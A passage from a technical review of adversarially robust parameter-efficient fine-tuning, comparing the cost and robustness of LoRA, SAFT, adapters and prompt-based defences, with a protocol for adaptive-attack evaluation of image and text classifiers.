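| Attack skips them | 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 | 11 × 2 = 22 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they ignore attention, normalisation and the time spent moving data. LoRA's matrices add about 5.5% to each pass, bringing its total to about 24 units in the first row and 23 in the second. LoRA should therefore take about 28% less time than full fine-tuning with the wasteful attack, and about the same time with the efficient one.

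### Why the measured times disagree

Yuan and colleagues, training on an RTX 3090, found LoRA clearly faster than full fine-tuning, but it was clearly slower in the SAFT experiments. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, report a third set of timings, for a Swin-B trained on Caltech-256 with seven-step PGD on an A100. The other rows are for ViT-B on CIFAR-10.

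| GPU | Trained part | Hours, full | Hours, small update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | LoRA | 11.17 | 8.10 | 73% |
| RTX 3090 | Patch embedding | 11.17 | 7.42 | 66% |
| RTX 4090 | LoRA | 4.86 | 7.08 | 146% |
| RTX 4090 | SAFT | 4.86 | 4.84 | 100% |
| A100 | Adapters | 13.50 | 13.27 | 98% |
| A100 | Linear head | 13.50 | 11.98 | 89% |

Image size does not explain the disagreement about LoRA. Both CIFAR-10 experiments cut the images into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Yuan and colleagues also found that LoRA took 71% to 73% as long as full fine-tuning on all five of their datasets. These included ImageNet, where the timings suggest about three times as many patches per image as in CIFAR-10.

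Their training on TinyImageNet took 22.96 hours, about twice as long as on CIFAR-10, for twice as many images. The number of patches per image was therefore probably the same on both datasets, although they give the TinyImageNet image width as 224 pixels. If so, larger images don't explain why LoRA did better on TinyImageNet in their experiments than in the SAFT comparison.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the attack computes gradients. Training only the patch embedding took 66% as long as full fine-tuning, and the count predicts 67% if the attack computes unneeded weight gradients. LoRA took 73% as long, also close to the predicted 72%. Zhao and Bagchi's attack seems to have skipped these gradients. Without them, the count for seven attack steps is 17 units for full fine-tuning and 15 for a linear head, a ratio of 88%, close to the measured 89%.

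If this is right, LoRA was faster on the RTX 3090 mostly because the full fine-tuning baseline computed unneeded gradients. Skipping them would cut full fine-tuning from 11.17 hours to about 7.8, slightly less than LoRA's 8.10, with no loss of robustness.

An efficient attack would remove LoRA's advantage, but it would not make LoRA 46% slower. Hardware might contribute, because LoRA adds many small operations that depend on memory speed. The RTX 4090 has more than twice the RTX 3090's peak arithmetic speed but only slightly faster memory, and full fine-tuning ran 2.3 times as fast on it. If LoRA's arithmetic sped up equally, it would take 3.5 of the 7.08 hours on the RTX 4090, leaving about as much for the small operations. Those operations should take at least as long on the RTX 3090, but the arithmetic alone would take nearly all of the 8.10 hours there, so too little time would remain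 for them.

The most likely remaining cause is a slower implementation of LoRA in the SAFT experiments. Neither paper links to its code, so this is an inference from the timings. Running both methods with the same code on both cards would show whether it is correct.

Other results also show that parameter count is a poor guide to training speed. Aurora has only 90,000 trainable parameters, but Yuan and colleagues found that it took 11.48 hours to train on ViT-B, longer than full fine-tuning, because it needs many extra matrix multiplications. Using standard adversarial training, Eskandar and colleagues measured 15 hours for 20 epochs with prompt tokens and 11 hours for 40 epochs of full fine-tuning. Each epoch with prompt tokens therefore took 2.7 times as long, far more than the slight increase the researchers expect from the extra tokens.

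SAFT doesn't speed up training either. Its quoted time also excludes the epoch that selects the weights, which would add about 0.12 hours. The paper suggests selecting whole rows or attention heads to make training faster. With an efficient PGD-10 attack, however, this could at most avoid computing the weight gradients for the update, which is one of 23 units of computation.

### Single-step attacks

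Using fewer attack steps saves much more time. By the same count, full fine-tuning takes 5 units with FGSM, the one-step attack, and 17 with seven-step PGD. The usual danger is catastrophic overfitting to this weak training attack.

Zhao and Bagchi found this much less of a problem when they fine-tuned adversarially pretrained networks. The table gives their results for Swin-B on Caltech-256, with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and training times for 40 epochs.

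| Trained part | Minutes, PGD | Minutes, FGSM | 8/255, PGD | 8/255, FGSM | 16/255, PGD | 16/255, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 810 | 231 | 50.24 | 50.13 | 34.45 | 24.45 |
| Adapters | 796 | 198 | 57.78 | 56.86 | 37.14 | 26.87 |
| Bias terms | 779 | 200 | 57.42 | 55.50 | 35.36 | 24.14 |
| Linear head | 719 | 140 | 53.43 | 52.21 | 31.07 | 27.23 |

Training Swin-B with FGSM took about a quarter of the time and lowered robust accuracy by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255, averaged over five datasets and these four training methods. For ViT-B, the drop at 8/255 was 1.85 points. The average gap was also small under AutoAttack, at most half a point on dogs and flowers, though that test used only 1,000 images per dataset.

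Small updates made FGSM training more stable. Full fine-tuning began to overfit at a budget of 12/255, adapters at 16/255 and bias terms at 24/255, while the linear head remained stable at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting the trainable parameters limits how far the features can change. Bias training did not overfit at 16/255, but it was 11 points less robust with FGSM than with PGD, because a single step is a much weaker attack at large budgets.

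Training fewer parameters also saves a larger share of the time with FGSM than with PGD, because the parameter update is a larger share of the computation. Adapters saved 14% of the training time with FGSM but only 2% with PGD. Using FGSM in both stages of RoLI cut training on dogs at 8/255 from 749 minutes to 182, and robust accuracy fell only from 36.56% to 35.34%.

These results may be slightly optimistic because Zhao and Bagchi report the epoch with the highest robustness on the test images. More importantly, all their backbones were already robust. Eskandar and colleagues trained prompt tokens on a non-robust ViT-B with N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts from large random noise. The network had 77.95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.1% under PGD through the tokens. The single step may not be the cause, since their multi-step baselines had only 3% to 12%, and both kinds of training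 attack left out the tokens. How well a single-step attack works for LoRA on a non-robust backbone is still unknown.

### Dropping tokens

Another way to save time is to process fewer image patches. Wu, Gu and colleagues point out in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of patches. Their method, AGAT, uses the attention values to decide which tokens to discard during training. With 65 tokens, attention between tokens accounts for less than 2% of ViT-B's arithmetic, so most of the saving on CIFAR-10 must come from the other layers, which also process fewer tokens.

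Yuan and colleagues combined AGAT with LoRA and FullLoRA. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, hours | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, hours | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 11.17 | 82.83 | 48.26 | 8.52 | 67.60 |
| Full fine-tuning, AGAT | 5.76 | 87.42 | 42.86 | 4.15 | 60.60 |
| LoRA | 8.10 | 84.11 | 45.13 | 6.15 | 60.00 |
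| LoRA, AGAT | 3.81 | 86.34 | 39.68 | 3.19 | 55.10 |
| FullLoRA | 8.38 | 87.12 | 46.94 | 6.32 | 64.00 |
| FullLoRA, AGAT | 3.93 | 89.47 | 41.03 | 3.23 | 58.90 |

AGAT roughly halves the training time but lowers robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises, perhaps because an attack computed on fewer tokens is weaker and makes training less adversarial. Combining AGAT with FullLoRA takes 65% less time than full fine-tuning and lowers robust accuracy by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 on Imagenette. As before, part of the time saved depends on the wasteful attack in the baseline.

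On a robust backbone, a single-step attack seems to be the better choice, since it saves about three-quarters of the time and loses only a point or two. Nobody has compared the two directly on non-robust backbones.

### Which savings grow with the model

Storage and optimiser savings grow with the number of weights. LoRA's share of the parameters shrinks as layers get wider, because at a fixed rank its matrices grow in proportion to the width $d$, while the full matrices grow with $d^2$. The LoRA and SAFT figures below assume Adam. The LoRA figures are calculated for rank 32 in the usual five matrices, and the SAFT savings are the SAFT paper's own extrapolations.

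| Network | Weights | LoRA parameters | Memory saved, LoRA | Memory saved, SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.2 million | 4.7 million (5.5%) | 0.88 GiB | 0.61 GiB |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 12.6 million (4.1%) | 3.21 GiB | 2.18 GiB |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 21.0 million (3.3%) | 6.75 GiB | 4.54 GiB |

Activation memory grows only in proportion to network width, so the weights and optimiser state take up a larger share of memory in wide networks. In chat models with billions of weights, this can determine whether training fits on the available GPUs.

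More tokens shrink the share of memory that SAFT saves. The SAFT paper's set-up has a large batch, which works against the method, but only 65 tokens, which helps it by keeping activations small. The paper is therefore only partly right to call this the least favourable case. With standard 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, ViT-B processes 197 tokens. A batch of 128 would then need about 16.5 GiB for activations, and SAFT's measured saving of 0.97 GiB would be a much smaller share of the total.

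There is no similar reason to expect the proportion of time saved to grow with model size, because every attack step still runs through the whole network. With an efficient PGD-10 attack, LoRA on a ViT-H should take about as long as full fine-tuning, as it does on a ViT-B.

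## Testing these defences with adaptive attacks

Saving memory or storage is of little use if a model only appears robust because the attack used to test it was weak. Small trained components are prone to this problem because changing a frozen model's gradients can be much easier than removing its adversarial examples.

### Why small parts invite gradient masking

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the images that the training attack finds. This loss falls if the network learns to classify the worst images correctly, which requires a large change to a steep, non-robust backbone. It also falls if the attack stops finding those images, which may take only a tiny change.

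In an invented example, a front end changes each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

$$g(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(20000\,x).$$

The output of $g$ differs from its input by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a unit on the 0–255 scale. The frozen classifier therefore receives almost the same image and misclassifies almost the same adversarial examples. But its slope, $1 + 20\cos(20000\,x)$, ranges from −19 to 21 and is negative for about 48% of pixel values. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so it would move nearly half the pixels the wrong way.

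Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered and note that even fully differentiable operations can produce them by accident. They describe two other causes of masking. Randomness in the defence makes any single gradient unreliable, and very long computations, such as many rounds of purification, can make gradients vanish or explode.

### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure depends on how much of the defence the attacker is assumed to know:

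- **The backbone only.** The original tests of the feature-guided denoiser and of Robustness Tokens made this assumption.
- **The backbone and the added part.** The attacker has the weights of both and can compute gradients through them together. Earlier prompt-tuning defences collapsed under this attack.
- **The whole procedure.** The attacker also knows any selection rule, such as C-AVP's choice among ten prompts, and any adaptation to the test image.

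Athalye et al. and Croce et al. both assume an attacker who knows the whole defence procedure. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the ones drawn for a particular image.

An attacker who knows more about the system is never worse off, because they can ignore the extra knowledge. But a fixed attack procedure can be less effective when it uses the gradient of the full system than when it uses the gradient of the backbone alone.

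### The front end with a skip connection

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found an extreme case of this. They placed DnCNN, a convolutional denoiser, in front of a frozen classifier. DnCNN has a skip connection that carries the image past its layers to its output, which normally helps gradients flow. They trained only the denoiser, using PGD and the usual adversarial loss, at a learning rate of about one millionth. Training lasted at most one epoch, while proper adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens.

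The table gives accuracy in percent with the front end, at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Without the front end, these networks had at most 1% accuracy under PGD.

| Network and dataset | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
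| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 62 | 0 |

Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by changing pixels and measuring the loss. The BPDA attack assumes the front end returns its input unchanged, so it uses only the backbone's gradient. An attacker with only the public backbone could therefore have broken the defence, even though AutoAttack's gradient attacks on the full system mostly failed.

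The complete AutoAttack would still have exposed the weakness of the single CIFAR-10 models, because it includes Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues avoided this by combining three models with front ends and picking one at random for each prediction. With ViTs on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had 96% clean accuracy and 74% accuracy under averaged gradient attacks followed by Square Attack, compared with 71.1% for the best model on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Under BPDA, the ensemble's accuracy was 1%.

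The ensemble passed because its randomness weakened Square Attack, which relies on queries, and its front ends weakened the gradient attacks. Square Attack keeps a random change if it raises the loss, but that comparison is unreliable when the model changes between queries. Three ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s without front ends kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, although plain PGD reduced them to 2%. AutoAttack's setting for random models weakens the test further because it leaves out Square Attack.

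AutoAttack can also fail against defences that involve no randomness. Boytsov and colleagues added a front end to CIFAR-10 backbones adversarially trained at different budgets. They compared AutoAttack with a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on the bare backbone and tests them on the full system. All figures are for an attack budget of 8/255.

| Training budget | Single, AutoAttack | Single, transfer | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, transfer |
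|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0 | 15.2 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | 56.4 | 32.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | 60.8 | 43.6 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

For the single models, the complete AutoAttack overestimated robustness by at least 17 to 26 points.

Boytsov and colleagues attribute these results to gradient masking by the front end. Query attacks did more damage than gradient attacks. The reverse is normal, and was true of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without a front end, which had 62% accuracy under zero-order PGD and 53% under ordinary PGD. With the front end, accuracy also fell slowly as the attack budget grew, and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely.

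Boytsov and colleagues found no infinite or undefined gradients and few close to zero, but the front end made the extreme gradient values 10 to 100 times more extreme. This would fit a rippled function like the one above, though they did not establish how such brief training produces the effect.

### Defences that adapt to each image

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure for every test image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except where noted. The static model is the same classifier without this procedure.

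| What the defence adjusts | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, through a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Image, to raise the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Image, to raise the model's confidence | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Image, to pass an attack detector | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Image, using a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
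| Image, using one step on a learned loss | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Image, to make altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Internal activations (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Image, using a generative denoiser | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The 34.5% is Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, which had given about 50%.

Five defences started from a robust static model. Four made it worse and one changed nothing. The defence that raises the model's confidence could not have helped, because it flattens the loss that attacks rely on without changing the model's answers. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, which gave 66.6% with and without the defence.

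The generative denoiser was the only defence to add substantial robustness to a non-robust model. Its robust accuracy of 33.7% is still well below the 45% that LoRA reached under AutoAttack, and it multiplies the running time by 176.

Some of the original figures were too high because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when its attack fails. Researchers who computed attacks on a robust static model and transferred them to the full defence were therefore testing mostly clean images. Transferring the strongest perturbation found for each image instead, successful or not, lowered the differential-equation layer's measured accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

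### Why a label of "adaptive" is not enough

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using known techniques. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested with attacks described as adaptive, but many of those tests had reused an attack designed for another defence.

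Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were usually simpler than the original ones. They attacked the full defence where possible and chose a loss whose highest values correspond to errors. An attack on C-AVP that only lowers confidence under the correct prompt would not meet this requirement. They also warn that adversarial training inherits the weaknesses of the attack used in training.

Later re-evaluations found the same problems. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that combines internal features from several noisy image resolutions. Its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A bug in the attackers' first version had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget.

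*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. PGD with true gradients had no effect on one of them, which had 78.7% accuracy on clean images and 78.8% under attack. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 10.9% with the identity as a stand-in, and to 1.0% with a U-Net, a convolutional image-to-image network. Other compression models, which produced more realistic images, kept most of their accuracy under these attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradient masking even in a small ResNet without a special defence, which kept 16% accuracy under one iterative attack at a budget of 255/255.

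Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can break published image defences on their own, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for models of that time. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, still found no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems.

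### PGD-20 and AutoAttack on the same models

Published tests of LoRA and sparse updates rely mainly on PGD and AutoAttack. The table compares the two attacks for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. The first four rows come from Yuan and colleagues and the last three from *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*.

| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 52.85 | 48.26 | 4.59 |
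| LoRA | 49.96 | 45.13 | 4.83 |
| FullLoRA | 51.50 | 46.97 | 4.53 |
| Aurora | 41.85 | 39.87 | 1.98 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.60 | 41.16 | 2.44 |
| LoRA | 41.58 | 38.63 | 2.95 |
| SAFT | 44.41 | 41.61 | 2.80 |

Models trained with small updates lose about as much accuracy as fully fine-tuned ones, so there is no sign in this comparison that they mask gradients more. For Yuan and colleagues' LoRA model, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.22 points, while switching to the CW loss lowered it by 2.82 points. Part of AutoAttack's advantage therefore probably comes from using a different loss.

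The front-end experiments show that agreement between PGD and AutoAttack can't rule out gradient masking, but Yuan and colleagues also found no sign of it with ZOO, a query attack. ZOO reduced an undefended ViT-B to 1.32% accuracy, so it was strong enough to be a useful test. Like FullLoRA, the LoRA model was more accurate under ZOO (56.79%) than under PGD. Yuan and colleagues' BPDA test gave 45.71%, though it is unclear which component the attack replaced, since LoRA contains nothing that blocks gradients. LoRA's robustness is therefore probably real, at least approximately. The SAFT experiments include no such tests beyond AutoAttack.

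### A test protocol

The following tests combine the recommendations of Athalye, Tramèr, Croce and their colleagues with the failures described above.

1. Attack the undefended backbone first. Its accuracy should fall to nearly zero, and every altered image should lie within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient through the whole system, including any selection rule or adaptation. Use at least two losses, such as cross-entropy and CW.
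3. Increase the number of steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. If each restart independently had a 30% chance of finding an adversarial example, one restart would miss 70% of them and five would miss 17%.
4. For a random defence, average each gradient over many runs. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5. Classify the final image several times with fresh random numbers, so that a single unlucky draw doesn't count as a successful attack.
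5. Repeat the attack with a simpler gradient, and transfer examples from related models. Keep the strongest perturbation even when it failed on the original model.
6. Run query attacks that use scores, such as Square Attack, and ones that use only labels, such as RayS. Run them on the undefended backbone too. An undefended ImageNet ViT kept 60% accuracy under zero-order PGD, so the 62% it had with a front end means nothing.
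7. Raise the budget to 255/255 and check that accuracy reaches zero.

Steps 2 and 5 depend on where the trainable part sits:

| Trainable part | What the gradient must include | Simpler gradient or source of transferred examples |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser or other front end | Front end and classifier | The bare classifier, with the front end treated as the identity |
| Pixel prompts, one per class | All prompts and the selection rule | Each wrong prompt in turn |
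| Prompt tokens | Tokens at every layer | The network without tokens, or with another trained set |
| Adapters, LoRA or sparse updates | The updated network | A fully fine-tuned network, or the same update at reduced strength |
| Prompts adapted to each image | The adaptation steps | The unadapted model, or gradients averaged over the steps |

The suggestion to weaken a LoRA or sparse update is untested. Doing so would extend the idea behind BPDA by looking for a nearby network with more useful gradients.

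A few hundred images are enough to show that a defence is broken, but too few to rank defences that work. With 500 images and an accuracy of 45%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on most datasets. With 10,000 images, it is about one point.

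## Adapters and soft prompts in text classifiers

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can't change text by a similarly small amount. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Defenders usually train against small changes to these vectors, while attackers replace words or characters.

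### Training on embeddings, attacks on words

With $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ for the embeddings of a text $x$ and $r$ for the perturbation, the training objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\Theta,\Phi}(\mathrm{emb}(x)+r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

PGD can approximately solve the inner problem because embeddings are continuous. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) took ten steps of length 1.25 within a radius of 5. Perturbing embeddings avoids an expensive search for the most damaging words, as *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) points out.

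Robustness to such perturbations does not necessarily protect against edited text. Suppose training covers a radius of 1 around the vector for "good", and the vector for "decent" is 3 away. An attacker can replace "good" with "decent" in one edit, but training never covers any point near "decent". *SemRoDe* (2024) describes word substitutions as large jumps that differ for every pair of words and far exceed the usual training perturbation. Conversely, a model that handles every real substitution may still make mistakes at points between word vectors, which no text can produce.

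Character edits cause a further problem because they can change the number of tokens, which perturbing a token's vector cannot do. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, give the example of "reactivate", which is one token when spelled correctly and three when misspelled.

Training on edited text avoids this mismatch, but the number of possible edits grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of five others, there are $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that adding some edited texts to the training data raised accuracy under attack on film reviews from 8% to 35%. Training to minimise an upper bound on the loss over all combinations of substitutions raised it to 75%.

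Many early papers did not check whether embedding-space training stops real attacks, according to *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021).

### Adversarially trained prefixes

Yang and Liu checked this for prefix tuning. They froze GPT-2 medium, a language model with 345 million parameters, and trained ten prefix vectors (a form of soft prompt) at each of its 24 layers. The trained prefixes take up about 2 MB, compared with 725 MB for a fully fine-tuned model.

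They used five existing attacks. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, VIPER replaces characters with similar-looking ones, SCPN paraphrases the sentence, and TextBugger changes both words and characters. The fifth attack, universal adversarial triggers, puts the same few words in front of many texts. For example, adding "lifts mates who" to the review "it's just filler" made the model classify it as positive.

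The table gives accuracy in percent on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two classes. Adversarial training used embedding perturbations.

| Trained part and method | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary | 93.68 | 24.77 | 4.61 | 30.15 | 17.74 | 23.89 |
| Prefix, ordinary | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| Full, adversarial, 3 epochs | 93.63 | 48.38 | 33.44 | 48.27 | 44.59 | 14.17 |
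| Prefix, adversarial, 20 epochs | 89.51 | 32.02 | 17.35 | 43.33 | 27.38 | 8.57 |
| Prefix, adversarial, 100 epochs | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 33.11 | 27.51 | 8.95 |

Embedding-space training carries over to some extent, roughly doubling the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model under PWWS, but it helped the prefix much less. Under PWWS and TextBugger, the adversarially trained prefixes were 16 to 18 points behind full adversarial fine-tuning. Longer training improved the prefix's clean accuracy but lowered its accuracy under VIPER and SCPN. Neither approach stopped the triggers, and adversarial training made them more effective against the fully fine-tuned model.

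Yang and Liu attribute the prefix's weakness to the difficulty of optimising so few parameters. They also tried a KL penalty similar to the one in TRADES, but clean accuracy stayed at 0% for at least the first 15 of 20 epochs. Adversarial training also increased the time for one epoch on AG's News, a set of news articles in four classes, from 20 minutes to 223.

After 100 epochs of training on texts altered by PWWS, the prefix reached 56.62% accuracy under that attack, up from 48.11% at epoch 20 and 26 points higher than after 100 epochs of embedding-space training. Training on PWWS texts also helped against the other attacks, but this benefit shrank as training went on. Accuracy under VIPER fell from 42.12% at epoch 20 to 23.01% at epoch 100, still far above the ordinary prefix's 1.92%. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that training on edited texts can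 improve robustness to many different word-substitution attacks.

### Tuning an extra prefix at test time

Yang and Liu's own defence leaves the trained prefix as it is and adds a second one for each batch of test texts:

1. Take the training texts that the model classifies correctly, and record its activations at the position where it predicts the label.
2. At each layer $j$, find the few directions in which these activations vary most, and compute the matrix $Q^{(j)}$ that projects onto them.
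3. For each test batch, tune the extra prefix for five or ten steps to reduce the part of the activations that lies outside these directions.

The loss in the third step is

$$\sum_j \big\lVert H^{(j)}(I-Q^{(j)})\big\rVert_2,$$

where $H^{(j)}$ contains the batch's activations at layer $j$. The tuning needs no labels, and Yang and Liu applied it only to the bottom three layers.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and only the first varies among correctly classified texts. An attacked text with activations (3, 4) then has a loss of 4, and tuning pushes the second coordinate back towards 0 but does not correct the first, even if the attack changed it. This may be a weakness. The correctly classified texts include both positive and negative reviews, so an attack that moved a positive review's activations to where those of negative reviews normally lie would not increase the loss.

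The results below are for an ordinarily trained prefix, with and without the extra prefix. In SNLI, the third dataset, the model assigns the logical relation between two sentences to one of three classes.

| Test | SST-2, without | SST-2, with | AG's News, without | AG's News, with | SNLI, without | SNLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.48 | 92.59 | 86.42 | 86.50 | 72.48 | 72.74 |
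| PWWS | 16.64 | 50.36 | 43.00 | 53.91 | 25.51 | 34.68 |
| VIPER | 1.92 | 44.65 | 24.55 | 24.93 | 29.69 | 33.64 |
| SCPN | 31.58 | 58.54 | 43.20 | 48.38 | 42.46 | 43.37 |
| TextBugger | 8.84 | 46.68 | 43.22 | 51.79 | 32.88 | 36.59 |
| Triggers | 5.05 | 85.72 | 52.20 | 76.47 | 30.20 | 71.03 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy under attack rose in every case. Random guessing would give 50% on SST-2, 25% on AG's News and 33% on SNLI. Under PWWS, VIPER and TextBugger, though, the defended model was still close to or below chance on SST-2 and only slightly above it on SNLI. On SST-2, the model was wrong almost every time without the extra prefix and still often wrong with it.

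Combining the extra prefix with 100 epochs of adversarial training raised accuracy on SST-2 to 57.55% under PWWS and 57.17% under TextBugger. Both figures are higher than those of the model with full adversarial fine-tuning, though that model had no tuning at test time.

The large improvement against triggers needs a stricter test. All five attacks are older than the defence, and none was designed to work despite the tuning step. If the search for trigger words left out the extra prefix, the 85.72% accuracy is probably too high, since defences that adapt to each image did much worse when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole procedure. The defence also benefits from batching, and its accuracy under triggers fell to 73.09% when it processed one SST-2 review at a time.

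### Adapters Mixup

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, train one adapter on clean text and another on text altered by a known attack. For each new text, they mix the two sets of adapter weights, $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$, and add the result to the frozen backbone $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_0+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}.$$

This avoids the problem of choosing one branch for every input, which affects some of the methods with separate parameters for clean and adversarial images. The coefficient $\beta$ depends on how uncertain the model is, measured by the entropy $H$ of its predicted probabilities. The first estimate of $\beta$ uses the clean adapter:

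$$\frac{H_{\max}-H(x)}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}},$$

where $H_{\max}$ and $H_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest entropies on 100 clean training texts. If these are 0.65 and 0.05, a text with an entropy of 0.20 gets 0.75, so the mixture consists mostly of the clean adapter. A second estimate comes from the adversarial adapter, and $\beta$ is the average of the two. If the defender knows several attacks, the method makes one mixture for each and averages them.

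Nguyen and Le tested this on five classification tasks with BERT and RoBERTa, two text encoders from 2018 and 2019. They used six attacks that had no access to gradients, four that changed words and two that changed characters. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy under the word-level attacks. "Unseen" means that the test attack was not among the training attacks.

| Training | Clean | Known attack | Unseen, 1 known | Unseen, 3 known | Clean, 3 known |
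|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 91.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 91.7 |
| Attacked text only | 55.7 | 69.8 | 65.8 | 68.6 | 55.1 |
| One model on both | 89.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 86.1 |
| Two or more adapters, equal average | 90.6 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 76.4 |
| Adapters Mixup | 91.6 | 71.4 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 91.6 |

Adapters Mixup beat the single model trained on clean and adversarial text by about five points against both known and unseen attacks, and it kept almost all of the clean accuracy. The advantage was similar for BERT. After training on three attacks, Adapters Mixup scored 66.4% against known attacks and 63.5% against unseen ones, compared with 61.1% and 59.3% for the single model. With one known attack, an equal average of the adapters did nearly as well against unseen attacks. Choosing $\beta$ for each text mattered more with three known attacks, where the equal average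 lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

The single model is a weak substitute for full adversarial training because it learned from attacked texts added to the training set, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes the attack as the model changes. Nguyen and Le also describe their test data as adversarial datasets generated by each attack, which suggests that the attacker never queried the mixed model.

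An attacker who knew about the mixing could exploit its reliance on entropy. Word-substitution attacks usually stop as soon as the predicted class changes, which tends to leave the model uncertain, so $\beta$ falls and the mix shifts toward the adversarial adapter. If the attacker kept changing words until the clean adapter was confident in the wrong class, $\beta$ would rise again. Nguyen and Le's tests don't cover this case, because their unseen attacks use different edits but don't target $\beta$.

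### Scarce data and natural noise

*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen et al., June 2026) covers only text and tests on typos, deleted or swapped words, and data from new domains. These tests are milder than adversarial attacks because no attacker searches for the worst edit, so the results measure resistance to ordinary noise rather than robust accuracy.

The basic method perturbs the embeddings with a single FGSM step, changing each value by at most 0.0001, and updates the small set of parameters on the perturbed embeddings. With LoRA, this made each training step about 40% slower and used almost no extra memory.

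The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this added on a small subset of Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions in 77 classes. The backbone was DeBERTa-v3, a newer text encoder. BitFit trains only the bias terms.

| Trained part | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
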